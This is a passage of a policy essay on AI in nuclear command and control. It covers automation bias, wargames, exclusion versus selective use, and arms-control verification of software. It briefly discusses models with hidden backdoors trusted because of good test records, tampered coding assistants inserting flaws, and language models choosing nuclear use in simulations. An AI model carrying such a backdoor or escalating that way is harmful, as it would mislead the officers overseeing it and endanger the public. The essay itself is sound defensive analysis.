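Most doubts about a warning system would first arise among the officers who use it. They may tend to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies (automation bias) or to reject its advice despite evidence that the advice is good (algorithm aversion).

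Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little have both killed people. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people, partly because the automated tracking and identification failed and crews habitually left the system on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

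*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on the subject. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to identify aircraft with advice from either an algorithm or a human. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this excess trust levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

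How competent the adviser sounded also mattered. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted that people would rely more on an aid if they heard it had undergone more testing and training. Such reliance is usually sensible, but it would help a saboteur, because a good test record would give officers a reason to believe a model with a hidden backdoor when it fails.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. The cadets showed less automation bias, which the researchers tentatively credit to military education and experience with AI. The difference could also be due to timing, because the public had answered by mid-2023 and the cadets had had about two more years to get used to chatbots and their mistakes. Self-selection could also have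 contributed, since fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested or conscientious.

Even if training helps, it is hard to apply to nuclear warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more errors of this kind when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers would therefore find it hardest to question a missile-warning system that had worked perfectly for ten years. They had trouble dismissing even the faulty displays of June 1980.

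Both experiments dealt with ordinary error, not sabotage. Training that corrects officers' excessive trust in software could lead them to repeat the Vincennes crew's mistake, especially if they have just been told that a rival may have tampered with it. A useful next experiment would give people reliable advice, warn half of them that an enemy might have altered it, and measure how many true alarms each group ignored.

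### Nobody dies in a wargame

Such experiments are best at measuring differences between groups. The organisers of the Gray Region game assigned exploits at random, so the exploit is the most likely reason that teams with one behaved more aggressively. The overall level of aggression is much less informative. About 9% of the plans for the second crisis included a nuclear attack, but this figure is not an estimate of how often a real cabinet would order one.

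It is unclear whether the figure is too high or too low. An imaginary nuclear attack harms no one, so players may order one out of curiosity. They may also hold back to avoid looking reckless in front of colleagues. One player who pushed for nuclear weapons reported that the team had "overruled and impeached" its head of government.

The lack of real stakes probably reduces players' fear more than their ambition. A player in a seminar room can be tempted by a clever plan, but will find it much harder to feel that their own city may be gone in half an hour. The wargame may therefore be better evidence of what people are tempted to do with an exploit than of what they would do out of terror. This is a reason for caution about its most reassuring result, that no team with only a weakness fired first.

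Players take such games seriously. Schelling recalled that some participants came to see a game as real, or as something that could happen. When Schneider and colleagues compared their online game with a survey that used the same scenario, 97.5% of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73% of survey respondents. This shows that the players paid attention, which is necessary but not sufficient for a good test of fear.

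The organisers also told each team whether it had a weakness, which gave teams more certainty than any government has. The game contained no AI and none of the uncertainty that Avin and Amadae describe, so it tested how people respond to a known weakness. A vague suspicion of weakness might frighten them less, or it might last for years and lead to slow, deliberate changes in launch procedures that a three-hour game has little time to reveal.

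The two countries in the wargame were also equally strong. Schneider's later article, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, suggests that a new nuclear state such as North Korea might need little prompting to fire first if it feared for its command system. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law threatens nuclear use if its leaders judge that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is on the horizon. An American cabinet can wait because it has hundreds of weapons at sea, but a leader with a few dozen missiles may feel unable to. The wargame is therefore better evidence about the United States and Russia than about the unequal pairs that worried Gartzke and Lindsay most.

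### When language models play the leaders

Human players are expensive and tire quickly, so planners have reason to try language models in their place. Researchers published at least two studies of this kind in 2026. *AI Arms and Influence* reports that leading models reason in sophisticated ways in simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* covers escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

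These studies matter here because planning simulators are supporting systems. Sophisticated reasoning makes a simulated leader convincing, but it doesn't show that a real leader would make the same choices. The models' choices may also depend on details that no strategist would think important, such as how a question is formatted. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites earlier work by Sclar and colleagues on this sensitivity in language models. If simulated rivals backed down too readily, planners could become as overconfident as the teams with an exploit, and they would have what looked like evidence from thousands of trials.

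One inexpensive check would be to have the models play the Gray Region game thousands of times and compare their choices with those of the 115 human teams. If simulated cabinets that had only a weakness often fired first, planners would have good reason to distrust the simulator. Close agreement would be less informative, because the models may have learned the human results from the published article.

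## What a nuclear state can do on its own

If a government distrusts the AI in a supporting system, such as a planners' simulator, it can stop using it without a rival's agreement. Specialists have proposed three policies. Exclusion would keep AI out of nuclear command and the intelligence that serves it. Selective use would allow it case by case, after testing. Wider use would bring it into planning and crisis decisions, because people find those hard. Supporters of all three agree that a human must decide whether to launch, but they disagree about how much of the work leading up to that decision a machine should do.

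### Exclusion

Avin and Amadae would write their ban on autonomy and machine learning into procurement rules and apply it most strictly to the components closest to critical decisions. They also want nuclear states to limit digital equipment in general, practise against simulated attacks, learn to trace attackers, and adopt procedures that give leaders longer to decide.

A state could also try to deter cyberattacks by threatening nuclear retaliation, as the United States suggested in its 2018 review of nuclear policy. Avin and Amadae think this is unwise. Threats have not worked well against spying and other covert action. A government may also be unsure whether an attack has happened or who was behind it, so the threat would add another way for a mistake to start a nuclear war.

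Their detailed advice is a table covering nine targets, from decision procedures to public opinion. For each target it lists what to do in peacetime ("protect"), when an adversary is probing ("detect") and after an attack ("respond"). These are the entries for NC3 and the supply chain:

| Target | Protect | Detect | Respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| NC3 | Redundancy, expertise, secure sourcing, isolation, survivability, cyber resilience, formal verification, cryptographic guarantees, acquisition guidelines; no autonomy, no machine learning, no external contracts | Monitoring, testing, ability to trace attackers | Quarantine, use backup, follow protocol, buy time, attribute |
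| Supply chain | Trusted sources, security requirements, better industry practice, custom-built systems for NC3 | Monitoring (may use machine learning), testing, ability to trace attackers | Assess, report, recall, upgrade |

A radio that carries launch orders to bombers, for example, falls under the NC3 row, so the government buys it from a source it trusts, keeps it off other networks, asks engineers to prove its most important code correct, and maintains a second way of sending the order. Staff monitor and test the radio in service. If it behaves oddly, they disconnect it, switch to the backup and follow a procedure written in advance. "Buy time" may be the most valuable entry, because it means that a fault in a radio doesn't force anyone to make a decision about nuclear weapons within the hour.

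The supply-chain row describes a process more like a car recall. When somebody finds a bad part, the owner assesses it, reports it, recalls every copy and installs something better. To do this, the owner has to know where every copy is. In 2026 the US Air Force was still paying a company to map the suppliers of its Minuteman III missiles.

Some of this advice would be very hard to follow. Taken literally, "no external contracts" would rule out much of the American command system, because private companies build and maintain it. The table also allows machine learning for monitoring suppliers, personnel and infrastructure but not for monitoring NC3 itself, where the Air Force already uses machine learning to detect intrusions.

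The row on conventional intelligence and surveillance contains the most demanding rule, "If entangled, treat as nuclear." This would extend the ban on machine learning to every conventional sensor that nuclear forces also use. The rule would cover more of the military every year as the Pentagon merges its command networks, and it might well have forbidden some of the AI that American forces used to find targets in Iran. Elsewhere in the essay, Avin and Amadae offer the weaker alternative of weighing costs, benefits and risks before using machine learning in shared systems. A government that did this would in effect be practising selective use.

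### Selective use

AI can run anywhere a computer can, so Herbert Lin offers five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* for judging each use separately.

The first is that people remain the most important part of nuclear command. Lin thinks the usual promise to keep a human "in the loop" is too vague to guarantee this. Software could do everything from reading satellite data to giving the president a confident recommendation. A human would still decide, but would know only what the software had reported.

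Lin's second principle is to judge AI together with the forces it supports. False warnings are most dangerous to a country that plans to launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads can destroy them, whereas a country without such missiles could wait to see whether anything landed. Third, Lin expects little from international agreements on military AI because nobody could verify them. The fourth principle is therefore self-restraint, and Lin gives six tests for it.

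A nuclear state can also use AI to strengthen human control. The Pentagon continuously checks whether people who work with nuclear weapons have developed problems with money, alcohol or discipline, and AI could pick out the reports that need a person's attention. That AI would itself be a supporting system, and an attacker who got into it might be able to have reliable officers suspended or keep an unreliable one in place.

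Some uses look unacceptable under almost any test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* describes automated retaliatory launch as highly risky and advises states to avoid it. For testing other uses, the Federation of American Scientists memo proposes that several American agencies, including Strategic Command, the NNSA and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, write a standard risk assessment together. Among other things, it would measure how often a model presents fabricated information as fact and how readily its operators defer to it. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would carry out the assessments. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Pentagon and the Energy Department coordinate work on the arsenal.

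This plan would give AI specialists a say in decisions about the arsenal. Its weakness is that Strategic Command, which wants to use AI, would help both to set the tests and to judge the results.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls for every nuclear state to have independent reviewers carry out fail-safe reviews. These are comprehensive, periodic checks that nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that tests could show whether a new technology worked. The Initiative warns that both assumptions may fail for AI.

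A periodic review can go out of date as soon as a supplier retrains a model, so reviewers would also have to examine how the military approves changes. The definition has a larger gap, because it covers only the "never" half of the always/never requirement. Reviewers who kept to the definition could ignore a faulty tool that left missiles unable to fire, because it would not cause accidental or unauthorised use.

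### Wider use

US Strategic Command presents AI largely as a way to decide faster. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) quotes General Cotton's 2025 statement to the Senate that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", with humans keeping authority. In 2026, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed AI integration as part of a "once-in-every-other-generation" modernisation, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*.

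Faster analysis could give the president more time to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need ten to detect and assess it, and an order needs ten to reach the crews, which leaves the president ten minutes to decide. If AI halved the time for detection and assessment, the president would have 15. The Federation of American Scientists memo accepts that better processing of sensor data could help in this way.

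An extra five minutes would be valuable, but a president who did not plan to launch before the warheads landed would gain hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* urges nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. They can do that without AI. A government with submarines at sea can wait much more easily than one whose missiles are all in silos.

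Faster analysis may also rush the people it is meant to help. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) warned that the most consequential risks may come from AI that speeds up decisions and shapes what commanders believe, even if it never has authority over a weapon.

Robert Peters, who runs the national security centre at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, cares more about understanding than speed. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, proposes that the Pentagon build AI models of how Chinese leaders make decisions. In his example, planners ask what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on the island of Hainan with conventional weapons. The model might give these answers:

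| Chinese response | Probability |
|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| A nuclear strike on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| A nuclear strike on Hawaii | 2% |

Commanders would treat the AI's answer as one input among several. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it can predict an adversary's reactions better than people can. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* similarly calls for judging these tools by their relative rather than absolute value.

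The standard is fair, since human planners have often misjudged their enemies, but nobody could tell whether a model met it. Peters's figures imply a 12% chance of a nuclear response. Analysts would have to see 24 such attacks in a row without a nuclear response to reject that estimate with 95% confidence, and there have been far fewer than that. Peters also argues that humans must keep the launch decision, citing a King's College London study in which AI used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated conflicts. That result is also a reason to doubt that AI would realistically imitate the leaders in Beijing. The model would probably be more useful if it left out the percentages and just suggested reactions that the planners had not thought of.

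### Repairs for missile submarines

The three policies are easier to compare when applied to a more ordinary tool. Suppose a navy buys an AI program to schedule maintenance for its missile submarines. The program reads sensor data and repair records, predicts when parts will wear out, and proposes when each submarine should go into dock. It resembles the agent the Air Force wants for Minuteman III.

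An unintentional error could take years to show. Suppose the program leaves a type of pump in service too long, which doubles the pump's yearly chance of failure from 2% to 4%. The United States has 14 missile submarines. If each had one such pump, the error would cause about one extra failure every three and a half years. Britain has four, so it would see one extra failure every twelve or thirteen years. Nobody would notice a pattern in that. Technicians would find the problem much sooner if they measured the wear on every pump they removed.

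A saboteur would do better to tamper with the submarines' maintenance schedule. Each submarine's dates could look reasonable even if the schedule put too many in dock in the same week, where a rival could find and destroy them together. A short conventional program could prevent this by rejecting any schedule that left too few submarines at sea. It wouldn't help against a spy who only copied the schedule, because the schedule itself wouldn't change.

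Lin's six tests give the tool fairly good marks.

| Test | The scheduling tool |
|---|---|
| Are the stakes low? | Yes for one pump, no for the whole schedule of a small fleet |
| Do companies use something similar? | Yes, airlines for example |
| Do people have time to review the output? | Yes, usually weeks |
| Can they check it against the facts? | Partly, since a part they replace early never shows when it would have failed |
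| Can they work without it? | Yes, as long as planners can still make a schedule by hand |
| Can they limit the damage if it fails? | Usually, if another boat or another kind of weapon can fill the gap |

Lin regards predictive maintenance as a low-stakes use in which errors might cause minor inconveniences. That is true of most parts on most machines, but Britain tries to keep one missile submarine at sea at all times. If a second is in a long overhaul, a breakdown on a third could leave the patrol uncovered. Lin says that the six tests have no common scale, but also suggests that a use makes more sense the more of them it passes. Counting passes could mislead a government, because it might be right to refuse a use that fails only the test on stakes.

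Excluding machine learning from NC3 does not settle whether it can be used in maintenance. Avin and Amadae's table recommends procurement guidelines, money for security, vetted staff and redundancy for research, simulation and maintenance, but no ban on machine learning. The table does include a ban for NC3, and American officials count the maintenance of nuclear forces among NC3's functions. Two officials who both believed in exclusion could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same tool.

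Supporters of wider use would probably connect the tool to war-planning software, so that commanders always knew which boats would be available. But an error in the schedule would then become an error in the war plan, and the tool would be harder to switch off.

What a navy gives up to keep a manual fallback also depends on the policy. Suppose the tool saves each American boat ten days in dock a year, or 140 days across the fleet. A navy that refused the tool would give up all 140 days. A navy that used it but had its planners draw up every fourth schedule by hand would give up about 35. It would also have to pay the planners, but twelve of them at $200,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, which is very little beside the price of a submarine. If the navy let them go, it would lose nothing until the tool failed, but would then have to relearn the job while its boats waited.

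On these figures, selective use with regular practice is clearly the best policy for the tool. The example also suggests that distance from the launch decision, which Avin and Amadae use to decide how strict to be, is an incomplete guide. The scheduling program is about as far from that decision as nuclear software gets, yet it could take submarines off patrol. Whether people would catch a mistake in time, which several of Lin's tests examine, is a more useful criterion.

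### Code that an AI helped to write

Exclusion has also become harder to define since 2019. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) notes that automation and AI have been part of nuclear weapons systems for decades, so a complete ban would mean removing existing equipment as well as keeping out new equipment. Many programmers now use AI to write ordinary software, and a finished program does not show which lines AI wrote.

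A government can still ban learned models from the systems it runs. If an AI assistant writes the program for a launch console, the console contains ordinary code that engineers can read and test. The assistant could introduce a flaw, by mistake or because somebody tampered with the assistant. Unlike the backdoor in Thompson's compiler, such a flaw would be in the source code, where a reviewer can find it.

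Reviewers may miss problems in AI-written code because AI can produce code much faster than people can read it. A state could let suppliers deliver only as much new code as its reviewers can check. Nuclear forces could probably accept that limit, since a launch console does not need new features every month.

A ban that also covered AI in the supplier's office would be hard to enforce. It could also do harm, because a supplier barred from searching its code with AI is more likely to leave flaws for a rival to find. Avin and Amadae's table seems to allow such searches, since it accepts machine learning for monitoring the supply chain.

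### The risks of old equipment

A state that is slow to adopt new technology keeps its old analogue equipment for longer, and an intruder on a computer network cannot reach an analogue circuit. Many parts of American nuclear command use analogue technology that the military is only now replacing. Hays lists network and supply-chain security among the problems that older systems did not have or had in a different form. Avin and Amadae likewise expect intruders to become harder to keep out as states move to digital equipment.

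But old equipment grows riskier every year. Parts wear out, as may have happened before the 2010 outage in Wyoming, and the people who understand them retire. The threats have changed too. Hays notes that China and Russia are now deploying weapons against satellites. An old satellite link that works perfectly could still be among the first things lost in a war.

Spares help when parts wear out, because worn parts usually fail one at a time, but not when a new program has a flaw that every copy shares. A government that modernises may therefore have fewer breakdowns but a greater risk of a very large one.

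A state that excludes AI from these systems can still modernise them. It can replace an analogue radio with a digital one that runs a short, carefully checked program and contains no learned model. It is hard to think of anything useful that AI would add to a radio that carries launch orders. Missile-warning sensors are a more difficult case, because machine learning might remove false tracks that hand-written rules let through. A state that excludes it from those sensors will have to accept more false tracks or pay for more people and radars to sort them out.

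## Why rivals find promises about software hard to trust

A state that keeps AI out of its missile-warning sensors may trust them more, but its rivals can't see that it has done so. American satellites can count Russian missile silos but can't photograph the software in the consoles underneath. If Russia promised that those consoles contained no learned model, the United States would have to take its word for it.

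Premise 5 is that rivals cannot easily remove each other's doubt about such systems, which hampers arms control. If so, it also makes a sustained improvement in relations harder, because a government that suspects a rival of tampering with its command system has reason to doubt the rival's other promises.

### How much trust is enough

A state can reassure a rival by acting in a way that shows it does not intend to exploit the rival. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd worked out mathematically when this can succeed. In a simple version of the problem, two states each choose whether to cooperate, for example by staying out of the other's command networks, or to break in. A trustworthy state most prefers that both cooperate, but an untrustworthy one would rather break in while the other holds back. Each state knows whether it is trustworthy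 itself but can only guess whether the other is.

For a trustworthy state, let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *T* for exploiting a rival that cooperates, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for being exploited, with *R* > *T* > *P* > *S*. Let *t* be the chance that the rival is trustworthy, and assume that only a trustworthy rival cooperates. The state can then expect

cooperating: *tR* + (1 − *t*)*S*

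defecting: *tT* + (1 − *t*)*P*

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

*t* ≥ (*P* − *S*) / ((*R* − *T*) + (*P* − *S*))

Here *P* − *S* is what the state loses by cooperating with a rival that exploits it, and *R* − *T* is what it gains by cooperating with one that does not.

With the illustrative values *R* = 4, *T* = 3, *P* = 1 and *S* = 0, the bar is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If the state then realises that a rival with hidden access to its command system could stop its missiles from firing in a crisis, being exploited becomes much worse. If *S* falls to −4 as a result, the bar rises to 5/(1 + 5), or about 83%. A government that thought its rival 70% likely to be trustworthy would have cooperated before but would now refuse, although its opinion of the rival has not changed.

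The calculation also suggests a remedy that needs no agreement. If the state installs backups that limit the damage, so that *S* rises back to −1, the threshold for cooperating drops to 67% and the same government can cooperate again.

### A first step of the right size

Kydd showed that distrustful states can build trust, provided that trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. A state can then send a "costly signal", an action that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by copying. In December 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would cut the armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. A leader planning to invade Western Europe would have wanted to keep those tanks there, and Western governments could watch them leave.

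The size of the step matters. Suppose the two states play the game twice, and the stakes in the first round are α times those in the second. An untrustworthy state has the same payoffs as a trustworthy one, except that it gets 4 for exploiting its rival and 3 for mutual cooperation. Working through the model with these numbers shows that cooperation in the first round identifies a trustworthy state if α lies between

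3*t* / ((1 − *t*)(*P* − *S*) + *t*)

and

3*t* / ((1 − *t*)(*P* − *S*) − *t*)

Below this range, an untrustworthy state will fake cooperation to exploit its rival in the second round. Above it, even a trustworthy state will not take the risk.

If *t* is one in three and *S* is 0, α can be anything from 1 to 3. If hidden access lowers *S* to −4, α has to be between about 0.27 and 0.33. The states can still reassure each other, but they have to start much smaller and have far less room for error. Real governments don't know their rival's payoffs, so they could easily miss such a narrow range.

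Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested the theory on 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, who played a game for money at Purdue University. A computer paired the players at random and set each player's payoffs to make them trustworthy or untrustworthy. Players knew the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. They played one round, saw what their partner had done, guessed whether the partner was trustworthy, and played again. The stakes in the first round were between 0.2 and 2 times those in the second.

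As the theory predicts, medium stakes worked best. At the lowest stakes, trustworthy players made up fewer than 60% of those who cooperated in the first round, so cooperation was weak evidence of trustworthiness. At the highest stakes they made up nearly 85%, but many trustworthy players no longer dared to cooperate. Overall, players cooperated much less than predicted. With odds of two in three, pairs of trustworthy players should always have cooperated in the second round, but they did so at most 54% of the time. With odds of one in three, they failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at medium stakes.

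Some of this caution cost the players money. With the best odds and stakes of 0.6, a trustworthy player could expect $0.91 after cooperating in the first round and $0.65 after defecting. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that policymakers may be more rational than students. But the students always saw what their partner had done, which made their task easier in one respect. When a government stops breaking into a rival's networks, the rival cannot see the change and may never have noticed the earlier intrusions.

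A government could show restraint by telling a rival about a flaw in the rival's command system. The rival's engineers could confirm the flaw and fix it, and the government would then lose a way into the system. Giving up that access seems to make the disclosure a good signal of restraint, but the rival would wonder how many other flaws the government had kept secret.

### Inspectors who learn too much

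Arms-control treaties often rely on inspectors to detect hidden behaviour. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom agree to limit weapons, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. But those inspectors would also learn where to attack. Inspections therefore have to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

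Between the world wars, naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could hardly miss one under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain objected. Its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty did not want foreigners to see the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspectors had revealed the shortage, France might have doubted that Britain could honour its promise to help against a German attack. A nuclear state with badly protected computers would have a similar reason to refuse inspections, even if it were keeping all its promises.

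Iraq had an even stronger reason to resist inspection after 1991. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until the American invasion of 2003. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. According to evidence Coe and Vaynman assembled, the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

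An inspector could read the code of a computer that supports nuclear forces to confirm that it contains no machine-learning model, but the same code would show an attacker how to break in. The U.S. Air Force could prove what its AI maintenance agent for the Minuteman III missile does by opening it to Russian inspectors, but they would also learn which missile parts were wearing out.

Inspecting a random sample of systems would not help much. Suppose a state has 250 command systems and hides a forbidden AI model in one of them. Inspectors who examine five at random have a 2% chance of finding it. For a 90% chance, they would have to examine 225, which would give them a detailed picture of the state's nuclear command. Their findings would also go out of date quickly, because a technician can install new software in an afternoon.

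Coe and Vaynman suggest three conditions that ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. One is a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state is complying, but Iraq's experience shows why a state might doubt that neutrality. Another is better spying, which lets a state check on its rival without being invited. Satellites made the first agreements on long-range missiles possible by allowing such checks. The equivalent for software is a computer intrusion. To confirm that its rival's command system was free of AI, a state would have to break into that system, and the rival could not tell the intrusion from preparation for an attack.

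The third condition is openness. A country with a free press and public budgets is easier to check from outside. The United States already reveals more about its military AI than Russia or China does, so Americans may be reluctant to sign an agreement that only their rivals could break in secret.

*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that rivals must first be open to a deal in principle, and that they do not seem to be at present. This is a fair objection to blaming verification for every failure to reach an agreement. But the two problems may make each other worse, since a leader has little reason to put political effort into an agreement that nobody can check.

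One successful arms control agreement shows how much verification can depend on measuring equipment. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. By 1987 the two sides had settled for much narrower access. They signed after American engineers devised a sensor that showed inspectors only whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

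### Telling a forbidden computer from a permitted one

Nobody has an equivalent sensor for AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies are much harder to limit than others using two factors, which are how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need closer inspection if the uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, inspectors will see much besides the technology itself. The table gives examples from the study's 24 weapon technologies.

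| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: several agreements | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Production of nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspection | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the treaty banning biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. The superpowers' attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons show how talks fail. In 1978 and 1979 Soviet negotiators wanted the ban to cover the American space shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Americans said they would never use the shuttle to wreck satellites but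 found no way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections close enough to settle such questions could create "an unacceptable risk" to American secrets.

They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone too. Inspectors would have to look deep inside a program to learn what it is for, but armed forces will use AI in so many ways that inspecting one program could reveal secrets about many others.

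This forecast is plausible for supporting systems, but the study offers no direct evidence about them. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only support weapons or carry communications. They thought that including these would have made their results look stronger, because most would have fallen in the dead zone, but that states have little to gain from limiting them anyway. Avin and Amadae would dispute that states have little to gain, since they believe all nuclear states would benefit from keeping AI out of one another's command systems. If they are right, the lack of agreements about supporting systems is a missed opportunity and can't be explained by states' lack of interest.

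The answers to the two questions also differ across parts of a nuclear force. A relay satellite that carries conventional as well as nuclear messages is clearly in the dead zone. A supplier's parts database is too, because it probably runs the same commercial software as a car company's. A missile launch console has only one use, so it falls in the same category as the production of nuclear material, where states have accepted intrusive inspection.

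The comparison with nuclear material is misleading here because the number of uses a technology has doesn't determine how much damage the loss of one secret could do. West Germany could let international inspectors into its reactors in the 1960s and 1970s because a reactor revealed little about how to defeat the West German army. A launch console has few uses, but a rival who understood it might be able to stop a nuclear force from firing.

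For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they own. Avin and Amadae's proposal that states refrain from cyber operations against one another's nuclear systems is one such rule, and it requires no software inspections. Vaynman and Volpe admit that under this approach a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. They think that risk may be tolerable for many technologies, but it is much harder to tolerate here because the damage from a hidden intrusion might first appear when an order to retaliate failed to go out.

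### Reasons to wait

Governments may prefer to postpone an agreement even where they could check compliance with it. Perry World House (2026) lists several obstacles to agreements on new technology, including the wish to stay flexible early in adoption. It cites Justin Canfil's article *The Opacity Trap* (2026), on why states wait to govern emerging technologies.

The Air Force's maintenance agent shows why a government might wait to agree to limits. The Air Force does not yet know whether the agent will work, so a government that promised now to do without it would be giving up something of unknown value in exchange for a Russian or Chinese promise it couldn't check. But a limit would be easiest to accept at this early stage, when governments know least about whether they want one, because giving up the agent will be hard once the staff depend on it.

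Some states do agree to limits early. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, Canfil studied agreements since 1850 that limited a technology in advance, and examined weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems in detail. He concludes that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose their lead soon. Such a state would rather freeze the competition than be overtaken. This incentive is probably weak for supporting systems. A government may worry about losing its lead in missiles, but it is unlikely to know whether it has one in maintenance software.

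Perry World House nevertheless considers the obstacles real but "frequently overstated". It argues that an agreement made now could stay relevant for years, because armed forces absorb AI much more slowly than companies improve it. Companies have also published some of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to without exposing a secret programme. The argument about speed is convincing for equipment that a military installs and certifies itself, but weaker for commercial products that a supplier can change with a routine update. Many supporting systems depend on such products.

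### Russian officers in Colorado

In the late 1990s, the United States and Russia both faced an accidental software flaw. Many programs stored the year as two digits and might mistake 2000 for 1900. Nobody could be certain how the flaw would affect missile-warning systems. A screen might show an attack that was not happening, or go blank when an officer needed it.

Neither the United States nor Russia let the other examine its warning software. Instead, they opened the Center for Year 2000 Strategic Stability at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado, which operated from 30 December 1999 to 15 January 2000. Russian officers sat beside Americans, watched data from American warning sensors and could telephone Moscow. If a Russian screen had shown incoming American missiles, the officers could have reported that the American sensors had detected no launch. On 31 December those sensors detected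 real missiles, which turned out to be short-range ones that Russia was firing at Chechnya.

A country planning a surprise attack could have put a false picture on the screen, but it would have had to fool the trained officers in the room or get rid of them, and either would have risked revealing the attack. The invitation was therefore much less risky for the United States if it was not planning an attack, which made it a modest example of the costly signals that Kydd described.

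The centre is good evidence that rivals can manage doubt about computers without inspecting them or being on friendly terms. Russia had suspended military contacts earlier in 1999 in protest at NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, and agreed to the centre only that September. More generally, an article in War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

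The Y2K centre is poor evidence that such cooperation leads to better relations. In June 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a permanent centre in Moscow for exchanging warning data, but it never opened. The Y2K centre had solved a problem that everyone expected to be over within weeks, and after that only the political reasons for cooperating remained.

Trust was also easier with the date problem than with AI, because the date problem was an accident that affected both countries on a date known in advance. A learned model can fail on any day, and a rival may have caused the failure. If an American officer asked a Russian colleague whether Russian tampering had caused a strange reading, an honest denial would sound the same as a false one. A joint centre is therefore much better suited to handling accidental AI failures than sabotage.

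There are still lighter arrangements for ordinary mistakes. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on a workshop where AI companies, officials and researchers discussed measures including crisis hotlines and sharing information about incidents. It notes that states dislike agreements that reveal too much about their capabilities, but that research into making AI safe is partly separate from research into making it powerful. Companies often publish their safety research while keeping their research into more powerful AI to themselves.

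Nuclear states could try the same with incidents. If an American warning model mistook a meteor for a missile, the Air Force could warn Russia about that type of error without handing over the model. It would have to decide case by case whether to share such warnings, since a description of how a model fails can also help an attacker make it fail. The risk would be smallest after engineers had fixed the error, or where both countries used the same commercial software and an attacker could find the flaw anyway.

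### A measuring device with a chip from 1975

Countries that agree to dismantle nuclear warheads face a similar problem on a small scale. An inspector wants proof that the object in a container is a real warhead. Radiation measurements can provide it, but the full measurements would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. A computer analyses the radiation and shows only a result, such as a green or red light.

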